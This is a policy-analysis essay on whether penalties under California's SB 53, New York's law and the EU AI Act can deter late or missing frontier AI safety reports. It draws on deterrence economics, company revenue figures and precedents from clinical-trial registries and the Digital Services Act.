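The argument against a developer's duties would be stronger in a state where it does no business. California's Senate Bill 53 sets no territorial limit, so a company that trained a model in Texas and never offered it to Californians could reasonably object. A court would probably resolve the objection by interpreting the law to exclude that company. The California proposal to let officials shut down a model would be far more vulnerable than any documentation rule, because a shutdown order could cut off users in every other state.

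### Pressure on Brussels

Soares reports that when the Commission announced an €890 million fine on Google under the Digital Markets Act, an EU competition law, Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and threatened that it would pay "a very big price". A fine on OpenAI or Anthropic for late paperwork could easily draw the same complaint.

The Commission isn't supposed to base fines on a company's nationality, and nothing in Article 101 of the AI Act lets it consider a trade dispute. But fines are optional. Officials can wait six months or ask another round of questions without giving a reason, and these delays are hard to challenge. Political pressure is therefore more likely to delay enforcement than to reduce a fine.

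The Commission did fine Google, however. The threat of retaliation may also make it choose its first AI case carefully, and a documentation failure has some advantages. A missing training-content summary is simple to prove, and the fine could be modest. It is also a weak reason for a trade war, which could either protect such a case from retaliation or persuade officials that it isn't worth the trouble.

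### The AI Office's staff

The AI Office had 145 staff in six teams in July 2026, a Commission official told Soares. Its regulation and compliance team had 34 people and its AI safety team had 38. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI said about 35 people were working on enforcement.

In August the office sent copyright requests to more than 30 companies, or nearly one for every member of the compliance team. Lawyers must read each reply, and engineers may need to check it. The Commission has proposed 38 more posts for its new enforcement tasks, which would bring the office to 183 people, but the new posts depend on the EU's 2027 budget.

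Outside estimates of the office's staffing needs are higher. Christoph cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain that recommended at least 160 people by 2030 for supervising general-purpose models alone. He also points out that the EU has few independent evaluators qualified to test frontier models. Meanwhile, the Digital Omnibus has added to the office's work by making it the supervisor of many AI systems as well as models.

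Checking whether a Model Report arrived on time is easy, but checking whether its conclusions are right requires people who could earn much more at the companies that write the reports. A staff shortage therefore does little to protect a company that files no report, but it does protect one that files a poor report on time. Touzet wants the office to concentrate on the few providers of the most capable models. That seems sensible, although it would mean letting smaller providers file late.

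### Years in court

Companies can also contest a Commission fine in court for years, and sometimes win. The Commission fined Google €2.42 billion in June 2017 for favouring its own shopping service, and the EU's top court did not give its final judgment until September 2024. Intel challenged a €1.06 billion fine from 2009 until 2024 and won.

If an AI developer were fined in mid-2027 and its case took as long as Google's, the final judgment would come in autumn 2034. A small case about a late document should go faster, but the first one will also raise the unsettled questions in Article 101.

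The short procedure may add to the delay, because a company has as little as 21 days and 50 pages to answer the preliminary findings and can later argue in court that this denied it a fair defence. If the judges agree, the Commission loses the fine.

An appeal doesn't suspend the decision, so the company would normally have to pay the fine provisionally or provide a bank guarantee, and it would still have to write the document. A long appeal would leave other providers unsure for years which of the Commission's interpretations the courts will accept.

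### The case for restraint

An authority has good reasons to hold back even when it could win. The Commission spent the first year talking to providers instead of threatening them, and a Commission official told Soares that the AI Office intended to continue a "constructive dialogue" after it gained the power to fine. Supervisors who depend on companies for nearly all their information have an interest in good relations with them. Many of the rules are also new and vague, which makes it unappealing to fine a company for guessing wrongly what the AI Office wanted in a kind of report nobody had written before.

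The most serious worry is that penalties fall on companies that report their own incidents. OpenAI and Anthropic both told the Commission about their hacking incidents before the public knew, and the Commission reportedly plans proceedings against those two companies. A rival that found a similar incident in its logs this winter might decide it is safer not to report it. The state laws create a similar problem because they give companies an incentive to write vague frameworks.

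Companies also complain about overlap. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, the American counterpart of CCIA Europe, counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), the association's chief economist estimates that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035. Almost all of that is extra tax revenue he expects from faster AI adoption, based on the association's own assumptions. The estimate concerns AI regulation in general, so it is very weak evidence about safety reports.

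The overlapping rules for incident reports differ mostly in their deadlines and forms. If the theft of a model's weights led to a death, the developer could have to report it within 72 hours in New York, five days under the EU Code and 15 days in California, in three formats and to three offices. Filing all three reports within 72 hours would meet every deadline, but the duplication is a nuisance during an emergency. The required contents are converging, and CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus around implementing and publishing safety frameworks.

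People who favour restrained enforcement can still support the laws. The American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that usually favours light regulation, calls mandated transparency "the right starting point" in *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

### The cost of an unused power

The opposing worry is that companies will learn from what authorities leave unpunished. A company that expects no penalty has less reason to finish a report before a launch. The organisations that wrote to the Commission before August argued that the regime's credibility depends on using penalties "in appropriate circumstances". Christoph similarly argues that if informal talks produce only vague assurances, providers will conclude that the office is unwilling to confront them.

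Christoph cites the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, as a precedent. The Commission opened proceedings against X within months of the law's duties taking effect, and later against TikTok, AliExpress and Meta. None of these early cases led to a fine in the first year. He says platforms took the law more seriously anyway, which is plausible, though he offers no measurements. If he is right, the Commission can act promptly without being harsh by opening cases early and deciding on fines later.

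The worry about honest developers also applies much less to fines for late documents than to fines for bad news inside them. Fining a company for what it admits in a report encourages others to admit less, whereas fining it for a missing report encourages them to deliver theirs, and filing a false one would be a separate and riskier offence. Authorities could therefore enforce deadlines strictly but treat candid companies leniently, for instance by reducing the penalty when a company reports its own failure. All three regimes leave room for this because they base the amount on the severity or gravity of the breach.

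The authorities' statements about how they choose cases only partly fit that approach. The Commission says it will watch market developments and the concerns of national regulators and citizens. Its lighter treatment of Code signatories, and of developers already talking to it, rewards cooperation but not necessarily punctuality. A cooperative company could therefore be late for a long time before receiving a formal letter.

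In the states, California's lawsuit against OpenAI and New York's September alert to AI workers both suggest that danger will come before paperwork.

The first regulator to penalize a company will be accused of singling it out, as OpenAI accused California of doing. Christoph suggests sending routine requests to every signatory of the Code, asking each to show how it keeps its commitments. These requests would take a small staff many hours, but they would also show which reports are missing and make it much harder for the first company fined to claim that nobody checked the others.

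## Whether the penalties are large enough to deter

Even if authorities acted on every late report, a company might still find it cheaper to pay than to wait. The economist Gary Becker gave the standard way to analyse that choice in a 1968 article, *Crime and Punishment*. He assumed that people break a rule when they expect to gain more than they expect to lose, and that the expected loss is the size of the penalty multiplied by the chance of paying it. A penalty therefore deters when

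p × F > G

where p is the chance of paying, F is the penalty and G is the gain from the breach. If a breach earns a company $2 million and the penalty is $10 million, the company breaks even when its chance of paying is 20%.

Two more terms make the formula realistic. Companies usually pay penalties years after the breach, and they can lose money in other ways, for example when customers leave or other people sue. With both included, a penalty deters when

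p × F × d + L > G

Here d is what a dollar paid later is worth today, and L is the expected loss from everything except the penalty. Borrowing costs give an estimate of d. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the company's prospectus, the newsletter writer thezvi puts the return on Anthropic's junior debt at around 8.5% a year. At that rate, a $1 million penalty paid after three years costs about $783,000 in today's money.

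A provider pays a fine only if an authority notices the breach, decides to act and wins, so the chance of paying is those three chances multiplied together. Suppose the AI Office always notices when a Model Report doesn't arrive, opens a case one time in four and wins four cases in five. The provider then has a 20% chance of paying. If the report arrives on time but gives a false date for a safety test, the Office might discover only one such falsehood in five, and the chance drops to 4%. The same maximum fine would then deter a missing report five times as strongly as a false one.

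Becker also pointed out that a government can save by bringing few cases and imposing a large fine in each, because investigators cost money and fines don't. The state laws combine a low maximum fine with small enforcement teams, and the low maximum probably reduces the number of cases too. An attorney general who expects to spend $2 million of staff time on a lawsuit worth at most $1 million needs a reason other than the money to bring it.

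### What the maximums are worth in revenue

The easiest way to see the size of a penalty is to ask how long a company takes to earn it.

| Company and revenue figure | Yearly revenue | Time to earn $1 million |
|---|---|---|
| Any developer at the states' threshold | $500 million | 17.5 hours |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.6 billion | 1.9 hours |
| Anthropic, 12 months to September 2026 | $35 billion | 15 minutes |
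| Anthropic, pace stated in May 2026 | $47 billion | 11 minutes |
| OpenAI, pace at the end of November 2026 | $50 billion | 10.5 minutes |
| Anthropic, pace at the end of October 2026 | $81 billion | 6.5 minutes |

Some of these figures are much more reliable than others. Anthropic's reported revenues are the most reliable, because a company can be sued for errors in a prospectus. According to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026), the company took in $16.3 billion in the first half of the year, and thezvi gives $16.8 billion for the third quarter. The total of $33.1 billion matches the roughly $33 billion for nine months in TheWrap's *Anthropic Prices Blockbuster IPO at $83 a Share, Defying AI Bubble Fears* (2026).

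The stated sales paces are "run rates", which scale a company's recent sales up to a full year. They go out of date quickly. AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* (2026), an investor research page, gives $47 billion for May. By 31 October Anthropic's own filing gave $81 billion, up $10 billion in a month, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Share Price* (2026). A run rate can also overstate what a company will earn if its customers cut back.

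OpenAI's numbers are the weakest, because the company hasn't yet listed its shares. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026) reports that annualized revenue had stayed at about $50 billion for two months, but in late September Axios, citing unnamed sources, put annual recurring revenue near $70 billion. A person familiar with the matter gave Bloomberg a third-quarter figure of $10 billion, or $40 billion a year (The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026)). The two companies have also counted revenue in different ways, so the table can't show which is larger. These uncertainties matter little for judging a $1 million penalty, because OpenAI takes in that much in 13 minutes on the lowest estimate and in under eight on the highest.

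The 17.5 hours in the first row is the most revenue time $1 million can represent, because the state penalties don't apply to smaller companies. For a company at the minimum size covered, New York's $3 million maximum for a later violation equals a little over two days of revenue, and a full year of its daily charge for failing to register, $365,000, equals under six and a half hours.

The EU's maximum fine is 3% of a provider's annual turnover or EUR 15 million, whichever is higher. That is about 11 days of sales for a provider with turnover above EUR 500 million, and more for a smaller one.

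But 11 days of last year's sales can be a small sum for a fast-growing company. A fine on Anthropic in December 2026 would most naturally have been based on its 2025 revenue of $4.6 billion, for a maximum of about $138 million. Anthropic brought in that much in 15 hours at its October pace. A fine in January 2027 would be based on 2026 revenue, and the first nine months alone put the maximum at about $1 billion. Waiting a few weeks therefore raises the maximum at least sevenfold.

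At Anthropic's third-quarter adjusted operating margin of 11%, which thezvi cites from Bloomberg, a fine of 3% of turnover would take more than a quarter of a year's operating profit on that basis. Without the adjustments, the company made a $1.3 billion operating loss over the first nine months of 2026, according to TheWrap. It could still pay such a fine, because it held about $131 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June, before its share sale raised another $107 billion.

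### Releasing two weeks early for $50 million

In Becker's formula, deterrence depends on the size of the penalty relative to the gain from the breach, not the company's revenue. The state penalties are tiny relative to revenue, but a $1 million penalty would deter even a very large company if breaking the rule would earn it only $100,000.

Suppose a company with $20 billion in yearly revenue has a new model ready on 1 March, but its safety report won't be ready until 15 March. Releasing the model on 1 March would earn it an extra $50 million in profit. That is a modest assumption, since the company takes in about $767 million every two weeks. If nearly all the additional revenue were profit, the new model would need to add only 6.5% to that. The gain could be much larger if a rival were about to release a competing model.

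In California, a $1 million penalty can't deter a company that would gain $50 million by releasing early, because it would still be $49 million better off even if it were certain to pay in full. The penalty deters only when the gain is less than $1 million and the company is nearly certain to pay.

The EU's maximum fine for a company of this size is $600 million, so the expected fine exceeds $50 million if the chance of paying it is above 8.3%. If the company would pay three years later, the fine is worth about $470 million today, and the chance must be above 10.6%. Both thresholds are below the 20% chance in the earlier illustration of the missing Model Report, so the EU's maximum would deter this company.

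That result depends on the Commission imposing the maximum, which it would find hard to justify for a short delay. If it set the fine at a tenth of the maximum, or $60 million, waiting would be the better choice only if the company's chance of paying were above 83%. With the three-year delay before payment, even a fine that was sure to be imposed would have a present value of only $47 million, so the company would do better to release early.

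If the chance of being fined is 20%, the fine would have to be $250 million to cancel the gain, or about $320 million with the three-year delay. The European Commission's text of Article 101 requires fines to be "effective, proportionate and dissuasive", and these aims conflict here. To dissuade, a fine has to be large enough to make up for the cases the Commission never brings, but a court deciding whether it is proportionate will look mostly at one company and one two-week delay. Judges would probably find $250 million excessive for a late but complete report about a safe model. The Commission could defend the fine much more easily if the company's emails showed that executives had calculated the $50 million gain before deciding to delay.

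### How the count of violations changes the result

The total state penalty for the same two-week delay depends on how a judge counts violations:

- If each state counts one missing document, the maximum is $1 million in each, or $2 million together.
- If each state also counts a broken promise in the company's framework and a misleading launch announcement, the maximum is $3 million in California and $7 million in New York, assuming that New York's later violations count as "subsequent" within one case.
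- If each state counts every day of delay, the maximum is $14 million in California and $40 million in New York.

Only the last method, daily counting, brings the total penalty ($54 million) above the company's $50 million gain. Even then, the penalty would deter the company only if the chance of paying the full amount in both states were above 93%. Daily counting is also the weakest reading of both laws.

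An unlikely reading can still affect a cautious company. If its lawyers see a 10% chance that both courts would count by day and a 90% chance that they would count one document, the average maximum penalty is $7.2 million instead of $2 million. Three-quarters of that average comes from the unlikely reading. Uncertainty about counting therefore deters more than the ordinary reading alone, but still far too little in this example.

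California's Unfair Competition Law could lead to much larger penalties. At $2,500 per violation, 20,000 violations would add up to $50 million. If a court counted each customer who saw a false claim about safety testing, a popular chatbot would pass that number within minutes. If it counted each false claim, the company might owe a few thousand dollars. With a range that wide, a company can't estimate the penalty with any confidence, and it has a reason to avoid a court ruling on how violations are counted.

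### Whether small fines are enough

The $50 million example assumes the company can only release without the report or wait. Usually it can also finish the report on time by starting earlier or assigning more people. If that costs $300,000, the company saves only $300,000 by being late, because it could have released on the same date anyway. A $1 million penalty then deters as soon as the chance of paying it exceeds 30%.

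The companies' own behaviour supports the argument that small fines suffice. Anthropic wrote in its endorsement of Senate Bill 53 that the requirements would "formalize practices" that it and many other frontier developers already followed. It published its plan for complying with the law on 19 December 2025, before the law took effect, and *Anthropic's Plan to Comply With State AI Law* (Wu, 2025) reports that it was the first major technology company to do so. Anthropic had campaigned for the law, however, so its early publication is weak evidence of how companies that lobbied against it will behave.

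Compliance takes staff time even at a company with experienced people. Anthropic's revenue in the year to September came to more than $6.6 million per employee, according to thezvi. At that rate, a company that has five people spend an extra two weeks on a report forgoes about $1.3 million in other work, which is more than California's maximum penalty. This overstates the loss, since taking five people off a product for two weeks wouldn't reduce sales by anything like their average share, but it shows why a manager with a launch date might resent the request.

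The argument also fails when money can't speed up the work. An outside laboratory may need six weeks to test whether a model helps with biological weapons, and adding staff won't shorten the experiment. It fails too when the company has finished the test but dislikes the result. Writing up the result then costs almost nothing, but publishing it could delay the launch or frighten customers, so the company gains as much from staying silent as it would if it couldn't do the work at all.

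Fear of copyright lawsuits may be why some leading developers that routinely publish system cards were so slow to publish the EU's training-content summaries. A summary takes little effort compared with a safety evaluation, but it can help copyright holders decide whether to sue. In *Bartz*, a class action that authors brought against Anthropic over its use of their books, the company made its first settlement payment of $450 million in August 2026, according to AllMind. A developer that fears a similar claim has a strong financial reason not to describe its training data.

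Small fines probably work for routine documents, which may be most of them, but they are least effective for the documents the public would most want to read.

### Investors, customers and other lawsuits

A late report may cost a company much more than the fine if it lowers the share price. Anthropic was worth around $1.5 trillion after its share sale in November, according to WGCU. A 0.1% fall in its share price would cost shareholders $1.5 billion, 1,500 times California's maximum penalty and about 30 times the $50 million from an early release.

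It is much harder to show that a late report would move the share price at all. Anthropic's shares fell about 13% from open to close on their first day of trading. Nobody could pick out a 0.1% effect from changes of that size, so executives are unlikely to plan around it.

Anthropic's prospectus warns that any safety controversy "could prove significantly damaging to our business" (quoted in Lansing, 2026, *Anthropic Wants To Set The Rules*), but this isn't good evidence that the company expects such damage. Companies list risks partly to protect themselves from shareholders who might later complain that nobody warned them, and risk factors fill 93 of the filing's 335 pages, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*.

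The summer's hacking incidents, which were far worse than a missing document, give a rough test of how investors and customers respond to bad safety news. OpenAI's revenue still rose nearly 50% in the third quarter, when the attack on Hugging Face became public, and in November the company was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. Anthropic disclosed its own break-ins at the end of July. In November it sold shares above its planned price range, and NDTV Profit cites reports that investors had asked for nearly seven times as many shares as were available.

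This evidence isn't conclusive. Nobody knows how much OpenAI would have earned without the attack. EconoTimes reports that its sales then stalled and that its quarterly performance was nearly 20% below internal projections, though the Straits Times mentions aggressive price cuts, which could explain some of the shortfall. Still, if customers and investors punished safety failures severely, the sale of Anthropic's shares should have shown some sign of it. A system card published three weeks late is unlikely to get a stronger reaction.

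Reputation probably matters more among the people a company deals with directly. A bank that buys a model may have rules about suppliers that break the law, and a safety researcher with several job offers may avoid a developer that ignores its own framework.

A missing report can also become expensive in a lawsuit about something else. If a model helps someone commit a cyberattack and the victims sue, their lawyers can demand the company's internal drafts and emails in discovery, when each side must hand over evidence. An email showing that the risk assessment wasn't finished at release would help the victims argue that the company had been careless. If releasing without the report adds a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing $450 million, the size of the first *Bartz* payment, the expected cost is $450,000, about half of California's maximum penalty.

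Listing on a stock exchange adds another risk. Shareholders who bought at a price inflated by a false statement can sue for their losses, so claiming to have followed a framework becomes riskier for a company once the claim reaches investors. This gives Anthropic a stronger reason to be careful than OpenAI, which has delayed its listing until 2027.

### Whether penalties for false statements make reports thinner

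Some people worry instead that penalties discourage companies from writing anything useful. Because California's law sets no minimum length for risk summaries, a careful lawyer would cut any additional paragraph, since it gives the Attorney General another statement to check and gives the company no legal credit.

Anthropic's prospectus supports part of this worry. According to the passage Lansing quotes, regulators have already used the company's disclosures as a reason to give it "heightened scrutiny" compared with less transparent competitors. The company has an interest in saying so, but the claim is plausible, because regulators can only ask detailed questions about tests they know exist.

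The state penalties are probably too small to do much to discourage companies from being candid. If adding a paragraph to a safety document carries a 1% chance of a $1 million penalty, the expected cost is $10,000. A company that checks its facts before publishing should also qualify for the law's good-faith exemption. Candour costs a company more through scrutiny from regulators, and from lawyers looking for evidence, than through the fine.

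However, higher penalties for missing documents could make reports less complete. Suppose the company in the $50 million example finds on release day that its tests are half finished. It can delay the release, publish a full report two weeks late, or publish a short report on time that covers only the finished tests. If the penalty for a late report were $300 million and a short report were lawful, the company would publish the short one. The economist George Stigler argued in *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws* (1970) that if the law punishes a small offence as heavily as a large one, offenders have no reason to stop at the small one. The problem is worse here because the short report, the least informative choice, might not be an offence at all.

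California's law, SB 53, leaves developers plenty of room to file on time but disclose little. *Assembly Privacy Committee Analysis of SB 53 (September 5, 2025)* describes the bill as prescribing no "particular standards" for the disclosures. Raising the maximum penalty without also specifying what reports must contain would therefore mostly produce reports that arrive on time but contain less.

This is less of a problem in the EU, where giving too little detail in response to a formal request can itself lead to a fine. A provider that is unsure how much detail the AI Office wants therefore has a reason to write more.

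### What legislators, developers and economists have said about the amounts

The committee described Senate Bill 53 as taking "a very light-touch approach" and did not claim that a $1 million penalty would exceed the profit from a breach. The amount makes more sense if legislators expected most of the deterrence to come from publicity, and saw the penalty mainly as a way to establish officially that a company had broken the law by missing a deadline.

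Wu reports that Anthropic has defended the law by arguing that it ensures companies' transparency commitments "can't be abandoned quietly". A company that wanted to weaken its framework would have to publish and justify the change, which would expose it to criticism whatever the size of the fine.

Lansing is more sceptical, and contrasts Anthropic's support for this "far weaker" law with its public opposition to Senate Bill 1047 in 2024. The contrast is a little unfair, because after lawmakers amended the earlier bill, Anthropic wrote that its benefits probably outweighed its costs. But the company campaigned for the law with the smaller penalties.

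Berman and Oberfield called New York's reduced penalties "modest," but even the original ones would have been modest for the largest developers. A company with $81 billion in annual revenue takes in enough to cover the original $10 million penalty in about 65 minutes, and the original $30 million maximum for repeat offences wouldn't cancel a $50 million gain even if the company were certain to pay it. The industry and the governor's office spent months negotiating over a tenfold difference that matters only when a breach is worth between $1 million and $10 million, or somewhat more for repeat offenders. Many documentation failures may well fall in that range, so the cut wasn't trivial, but it didn't decide whether the law could restrain a company in a race with its rivals.

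Economists would also question whether penalties should aim to cancel the company's gain. A. Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell argued in *Punitive Damages* (1998) that a wrongdoer should pay the harm it caused divided by the chance of being held liable. If a two-week delay in documentation does $2 million of harm and the chance of being held liable is 20%, the penalty should be $10 million. A company that gains $50 million by releasing early would still do so and pay the penalty if held liable. On this view that outcome is acceptable, because the early release is worth more than the harm.

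Setting the penalty at the average harm divided by the chance of payment suits a law that lets companies break a rule if they pay for the harm better than a law that requires them to publish. The harm from a late safety report is also very hard to estimate. It is usually close to zero, but occasionally the report would have warned people about a grave danger. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the missing report would have revealed a risk that goes on to cause $1 billion in damage that publishing on time would have prevented. The average harm is then $10 million, and with a 20% chance of payment the penalty should be $50 million. At the same 20% chance, California's maximum is high enough only if the average harm is below $200,000. The state penalties therefore also look too low by this standard, except for delays that hardly matter.

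### Comparing designs

The table compares penalties that legislators have passed, proposed or abandoned, using the same example of a company with $20 billion in yearly revenue, a report that is 14 days late and a gain of $50 million. Some of these penalties don't currently apply to safety reports.

| Design | Maximum for the delay | Chance of payment needed to deter |
|---|---|---|
| New York's $1,000 a day, if it covered safety reports | $14,000 | Can't deter |
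| California, one violation | $1 million | Can't deter |
| New York's bill before the cut, first violation | $10 million | Can't deter |
| $1 million a day, as in the federal FRONTIER Act | $14 million | Can't deter |
| 10% of the cost of training computation, if that cost was $1 billion | $100 million | 50% |
| 3% of yearly turnover | $600 million | 8.3% |
| Holding the release until the report is ready | The whole gain | No penalty needed |

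Of the monetary penalties in the table, only a fine set as a percentage of turnover deters when the chance of having to pay is realistic. It works for companies of very different sizes without legislators having to update it. But turnover is only loosely related to what a company gains from a breach. A technology group with $400 billion in sales might gain very little from releasing a minor model early, yet face a maximum fine of $12 billion if the Commission can count the whole group's turnover. A young company with little revenue last year might gain a commanding position in the market and risk only EUR 15 million.

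Basing penalties on the cost of training, as Senate Bill 1047 would have done, makes some sense because a company that spent $1 billion on a model presumably expects to earn a lot from it. That cost would be hard to establish in a dispute, though, because developers train many models on shared computers and discard most of them. Anthropic spent $7.3 billion on computing capacity in 2025, according to the Wall Street Journal as quoted by thezvi, and an outsider would struggle to say how much of that was spent on any one model.

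Daily penalties, unlike a single fixed penalty, give a company a reason to finish quickly. They stop a delay when the daily amount, multiplied by the chance of paying, exceeds the daily gain. In the example the gain is about $3.6 million a day, so even $1 million a day is too little. Over time, the advantage of releasing early shrinks as rivals catch up, but the penalty continues to accrue. A company that ignored the duty for a year would owe $365 million at $1 million a day. Daily penalties are therefore better at ending long refusals than at preventing short delays.

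The charge would deter even less if it started only after a formal order, as the EU's periodic penalty payments for AI systems do. At the EU's rate, this company would owe up to about $2.7 million a day, but a two-week delay might end before the AI Office had written the order.

A court could also order the company to give up its profits from the breach, as California is asking in its lawsuit against OpenAI. This targets the gain directly, but it doesn't deter unless the company is certain to be caught. If the company has a 20% chance of paying, it should owe five times those profits. The state also has to prove how much of a model's revenue came from the two weeks before its report appeared, and the company has the only good data.

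Holding a release until the company files its report avoids that calculation. The company can't profit from launching early, so the regulator doesn't need to estimate what an early launch would be worth or win a lawsuit years later.

However, holding a model makes an official's mistake much more expensive. If an official wrongly decides that a complete report is missing a section and holds the model for two weeks, the company loses $50 million, which is fifty times California's maximum penalty for filing an incomplete report. Its customers also lose access to the model. A small office that receives several reports in the same week could cause similar delays without making a mistake. To avoid delays, officials might check only that each required heading is present, which would encourage companies to file thin reports on time.

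One compromise is to block a model's release only until the company submits a complete set of documents. The company could then release the model without waiting for officials to read them. False or empty reports would still require penalties, but courts could decide those cases without delaying the launch. New York already has a rule like this for its registration form, but not for its safety reports.

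Developers have begun to argue for stronger powers than fines. Cesar Fernandez, who handles Anthropic's relations with state and local governments, told WIRED (2026) that "transparency and self reporting are no longer sufficient" for the most powerful systems. The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* reports that the company's proposal would also require testing, independent evaluation and regular risk reports. According to Lansing, who cites Politico, a draft bill Anthropic has shown lawmakers would let the government block a model that posed an imminent risk of killing more than 50 people.

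A late report wouldn't meet that test. But the power could still give companies a reason to report on time, because an official deciding whether a model is dangerous would start with its safety report, and a developer without one would have little evidence in its defence.

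## What penalties for late disclosure have achieved in other fields

By early December 2026, no authority appeared to have collected a penalty for a late or missing frontier AI safety document. The closest evidence on whether such penalties work comes from other fields where people or companies had to meet a deadline or provide accurate information. Most of this evidence is weak, and only one case, about parents collecting their children, was an experiment with a control group.

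### A large fine that nobody paid

Clinical trials resemble frontier AI because the organisation that runs a trial, called its sponsor, has to publish results it may not like. A US law from 2007 requires the sponsors of many drug and device trials to post results on a public website, ClinicalTrials.gov, within a year of the last measurement of the trial's main outcome. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can fine a sponsor more than $10,000 for each day the results are late. Detailed rules on which trials the law covers took effect only in 2017, and the first deadlines under them fell in January 2018.

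*Compliance With Legal Requirement To Report Clinical Trial Results On ClinicalTrials.gov* (DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre, 2020) used the registry as it stood in September 2019 to identify every trial whose results were due.

| Result by September 2019 | Trials | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Reported on time | 1,722 | 40.9% |
| Reported late | 964 | 22.9% |
| Not reported | 1,523 | 36.2% |
| All trials due | 4,209 | 100% |

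"Compliance with legal requirement to report clinical trial results on ClinicalTrials.gov" (2020) found that sponsors missed the reporting deadline for 59% of trials despite the threat of daily fines. The study found no record that the FDA had fined anyone, and estimated that strict enforcement could have brought in over $4 billion. At the 2019 rate of $12,103 a day, a sponsor that reported one trial a year late could in theory have owed about $4.4 million, more than four times California's maximum for a missing AI safety report.

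The deadline seems to have had some effect even without fines. Sponsors, especially companies, posted far more results as the due date approached. The median time from completion to reporting was 424 days, which is 59 days past the deadline. After adjusting for other differences, DeVito and colleagues found that the odds of reporting on time were about three times as high for companies as for universities and other sponsors outside the US government. Experience mattered too, with odds about twelve times as high for the sponsors with the most registered trials as for those with the fewest. The US government did worst, reporting 31.4% of its trials on time.

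Once a trial was overdue, though, a company was more likely than other sponsors to leave it unreported. This may be because companies have staff who handle routine paperwork, so the results still missing after a year are more often the ones they would rather not publish. The researchers didn't test this explanation, but it would fit an earlier case. The Good Men Project's *In a Long-Awaited Move, FDA Enforces Trial Result Transparency* reports that SmithKline Beecham hid results showing that its antidepressant paroxetine didn't help adolescents and increased their suicidal thoughts and behaviours.

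The 2020 figures can't show what would have happened if the FDA had imposed the fines, because no comparable group of sponsors faced real ones. They also can't show whether the 2017 rules helped, because the earlier study isn't directly comparable. Anderson and colleagues found in 2015 that only 13.4% of trials reported results on time, but they counted some trials that the law turned out not to cover. Compliance with European rules on trial results was little better than in the 2020 figures, at 49.5% in a 2018 check by some of the same researchers.

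A missing registry entry doesn't always mean that the results are secret. *Registration and reporting of clinical trials affiliated with California universities* covers 1,091 trials that finished between 2014 and 2017. Only 46% had summary results in a registry, but 69% had a journal article, and 81% had reported results somewhere within five years. The sample included trials that the law didn't cover, so these figures don't measure legal compliance. But they suggest that people will often publish in the form that suits them and skip the official one. An AI developer could similarly publish an enthusiastic blog post about its safety tests and leave out the required risk summaries.

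### What happened when the FDA began writing letters

The FDA told DeVito and colleagues in 2018 that it wanted voluntary compliance without legal action, and that it focused on high-risk trials and repeat offenders. According to the law firm McDermott's *FDA refuses to be ghosted on clinical trial data*, the agency has sent 232 "pre-notices", or first warnings, since 2013. It followed up with a formal notice of noncompliance only eight times and, as of spring 2026, had not fined anyone.

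The drop from 232 to eight may mean that the warning letters worked, with most sponsors posting their results after the first one. But the FDA may also have let some cases go, and the two totals alone don't distinguish between these explanations.

The FDA then sent letters on a much larger scale, messaging more than 2,200 companies and researchers about more than 3,000 trials on 30 March 2026, according to TranspariMED's *FDA prods more than 2,200 companies and universities over missing clinical trial* (2026). TranspariMED, a campaign group, says most of these institutions had never heard from the FDA about their duty to disclose results. The FDA described the messages as reminders, and complained that companies and researchers often fail to disclose negative results.

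The FDA found that sponsors of about 30% of covered trials appeared to be breaking the law on reporting results in 2026, according to The Good Men Project. DeVito and colleagues found that 36% of results were missing in 2019. Reporting may therefore have improved a little during years without any fines, though the two analyses probably counted trials differently.

DeVito now has more confidence in letters. In 2020 he and his co-authors argued that compliance would improve only when regulators routinely fined sponsors, but in 2026 he said that simply letting people know "might scare enough people into reporting". It isn't yet clear how many of the 3,000 trials have reported since March.

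In October the FDA went further and sent formal notices to two sponsors, Duchesnay and Addex Pharma (Russo, 2026, *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data*). Sponsors then have 30 days to act before the agency can take enforcement action, according to Russo.

McDermott points out that an overdue report from an old trial can also cause trouble for a drug company's future products, because a company applying to sell a new product must certify that it has met the registry rules. New York's bar on unregistered AI developers is not linked to safety reports in this way.

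### The first fine under the Digital Services Act

The European Commission has fined one company for transparency failures under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. The case is a good guide to how long an AI Act case could take, because the two laws have similar procedures.

The European Commission fined the social network X €120 million on 5 December 2025, almost two years after it opened proceedings on 18 December 2023 (Bellissens, 2026, *European Commission fines X €120 million under the Digital Services Act*). X had known the case against it for nearly 17 months, since the Commission sent it preliminary findings in July 2024. This was the first non-compliance decision against any platform under the Act, according to *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision* (Pingen, 2026).

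The Commission found that X had broken three duties. Its paid blue checkmark misled users about whether an account was genuine, its public archive of advertisements was incomplete and unreliable, and it made public data too hard for researchers to get. The last two duties are fairly close to the AI Act's documentation duties, since both required X to make information available.

Bellissens reports that the Commission based the fine on the gravity, duration and impact of the breaches. The law allows fines of up to 6% of worldwide turnover, twice the percentage the AI Act sets for model providers.

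If the Commission opened a case against an AI developer in December 2026 and took as long as it did with X, the fine would come in late November 2028. A case about a missing document should be faster, because it is easier to see that a company never published its training-content summary than to decide whether a checkmark misleads people. But even if the case took only a year, the developer could release several more models before paying anything.

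The threat of a fine has a mixed record of changing behaviour. X was still in breach after two years of proceedings. By contrast, Table.Media's *Commission imposes first penalty against X* (2025) reports that the Commission closed an investigation into TikTok after the company made commitments. The AI Act doesn't let a provider whose only failing is a late document end an investigation this way.

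The fine's effect on X is harder to judge, because Bellissens and Pingen both wrote within weeks of the decision, too early to see whether X repaired its advertising archive. In any case, one fine on a company with an unusually combative owner would be weak evidence of how other companies respond.

### Misleading answers in merger cases

The European Commission can fine companies that want to merge if they don't give it correct information. This power is probably the best comparison for the AI Act's fines for misleading replies.

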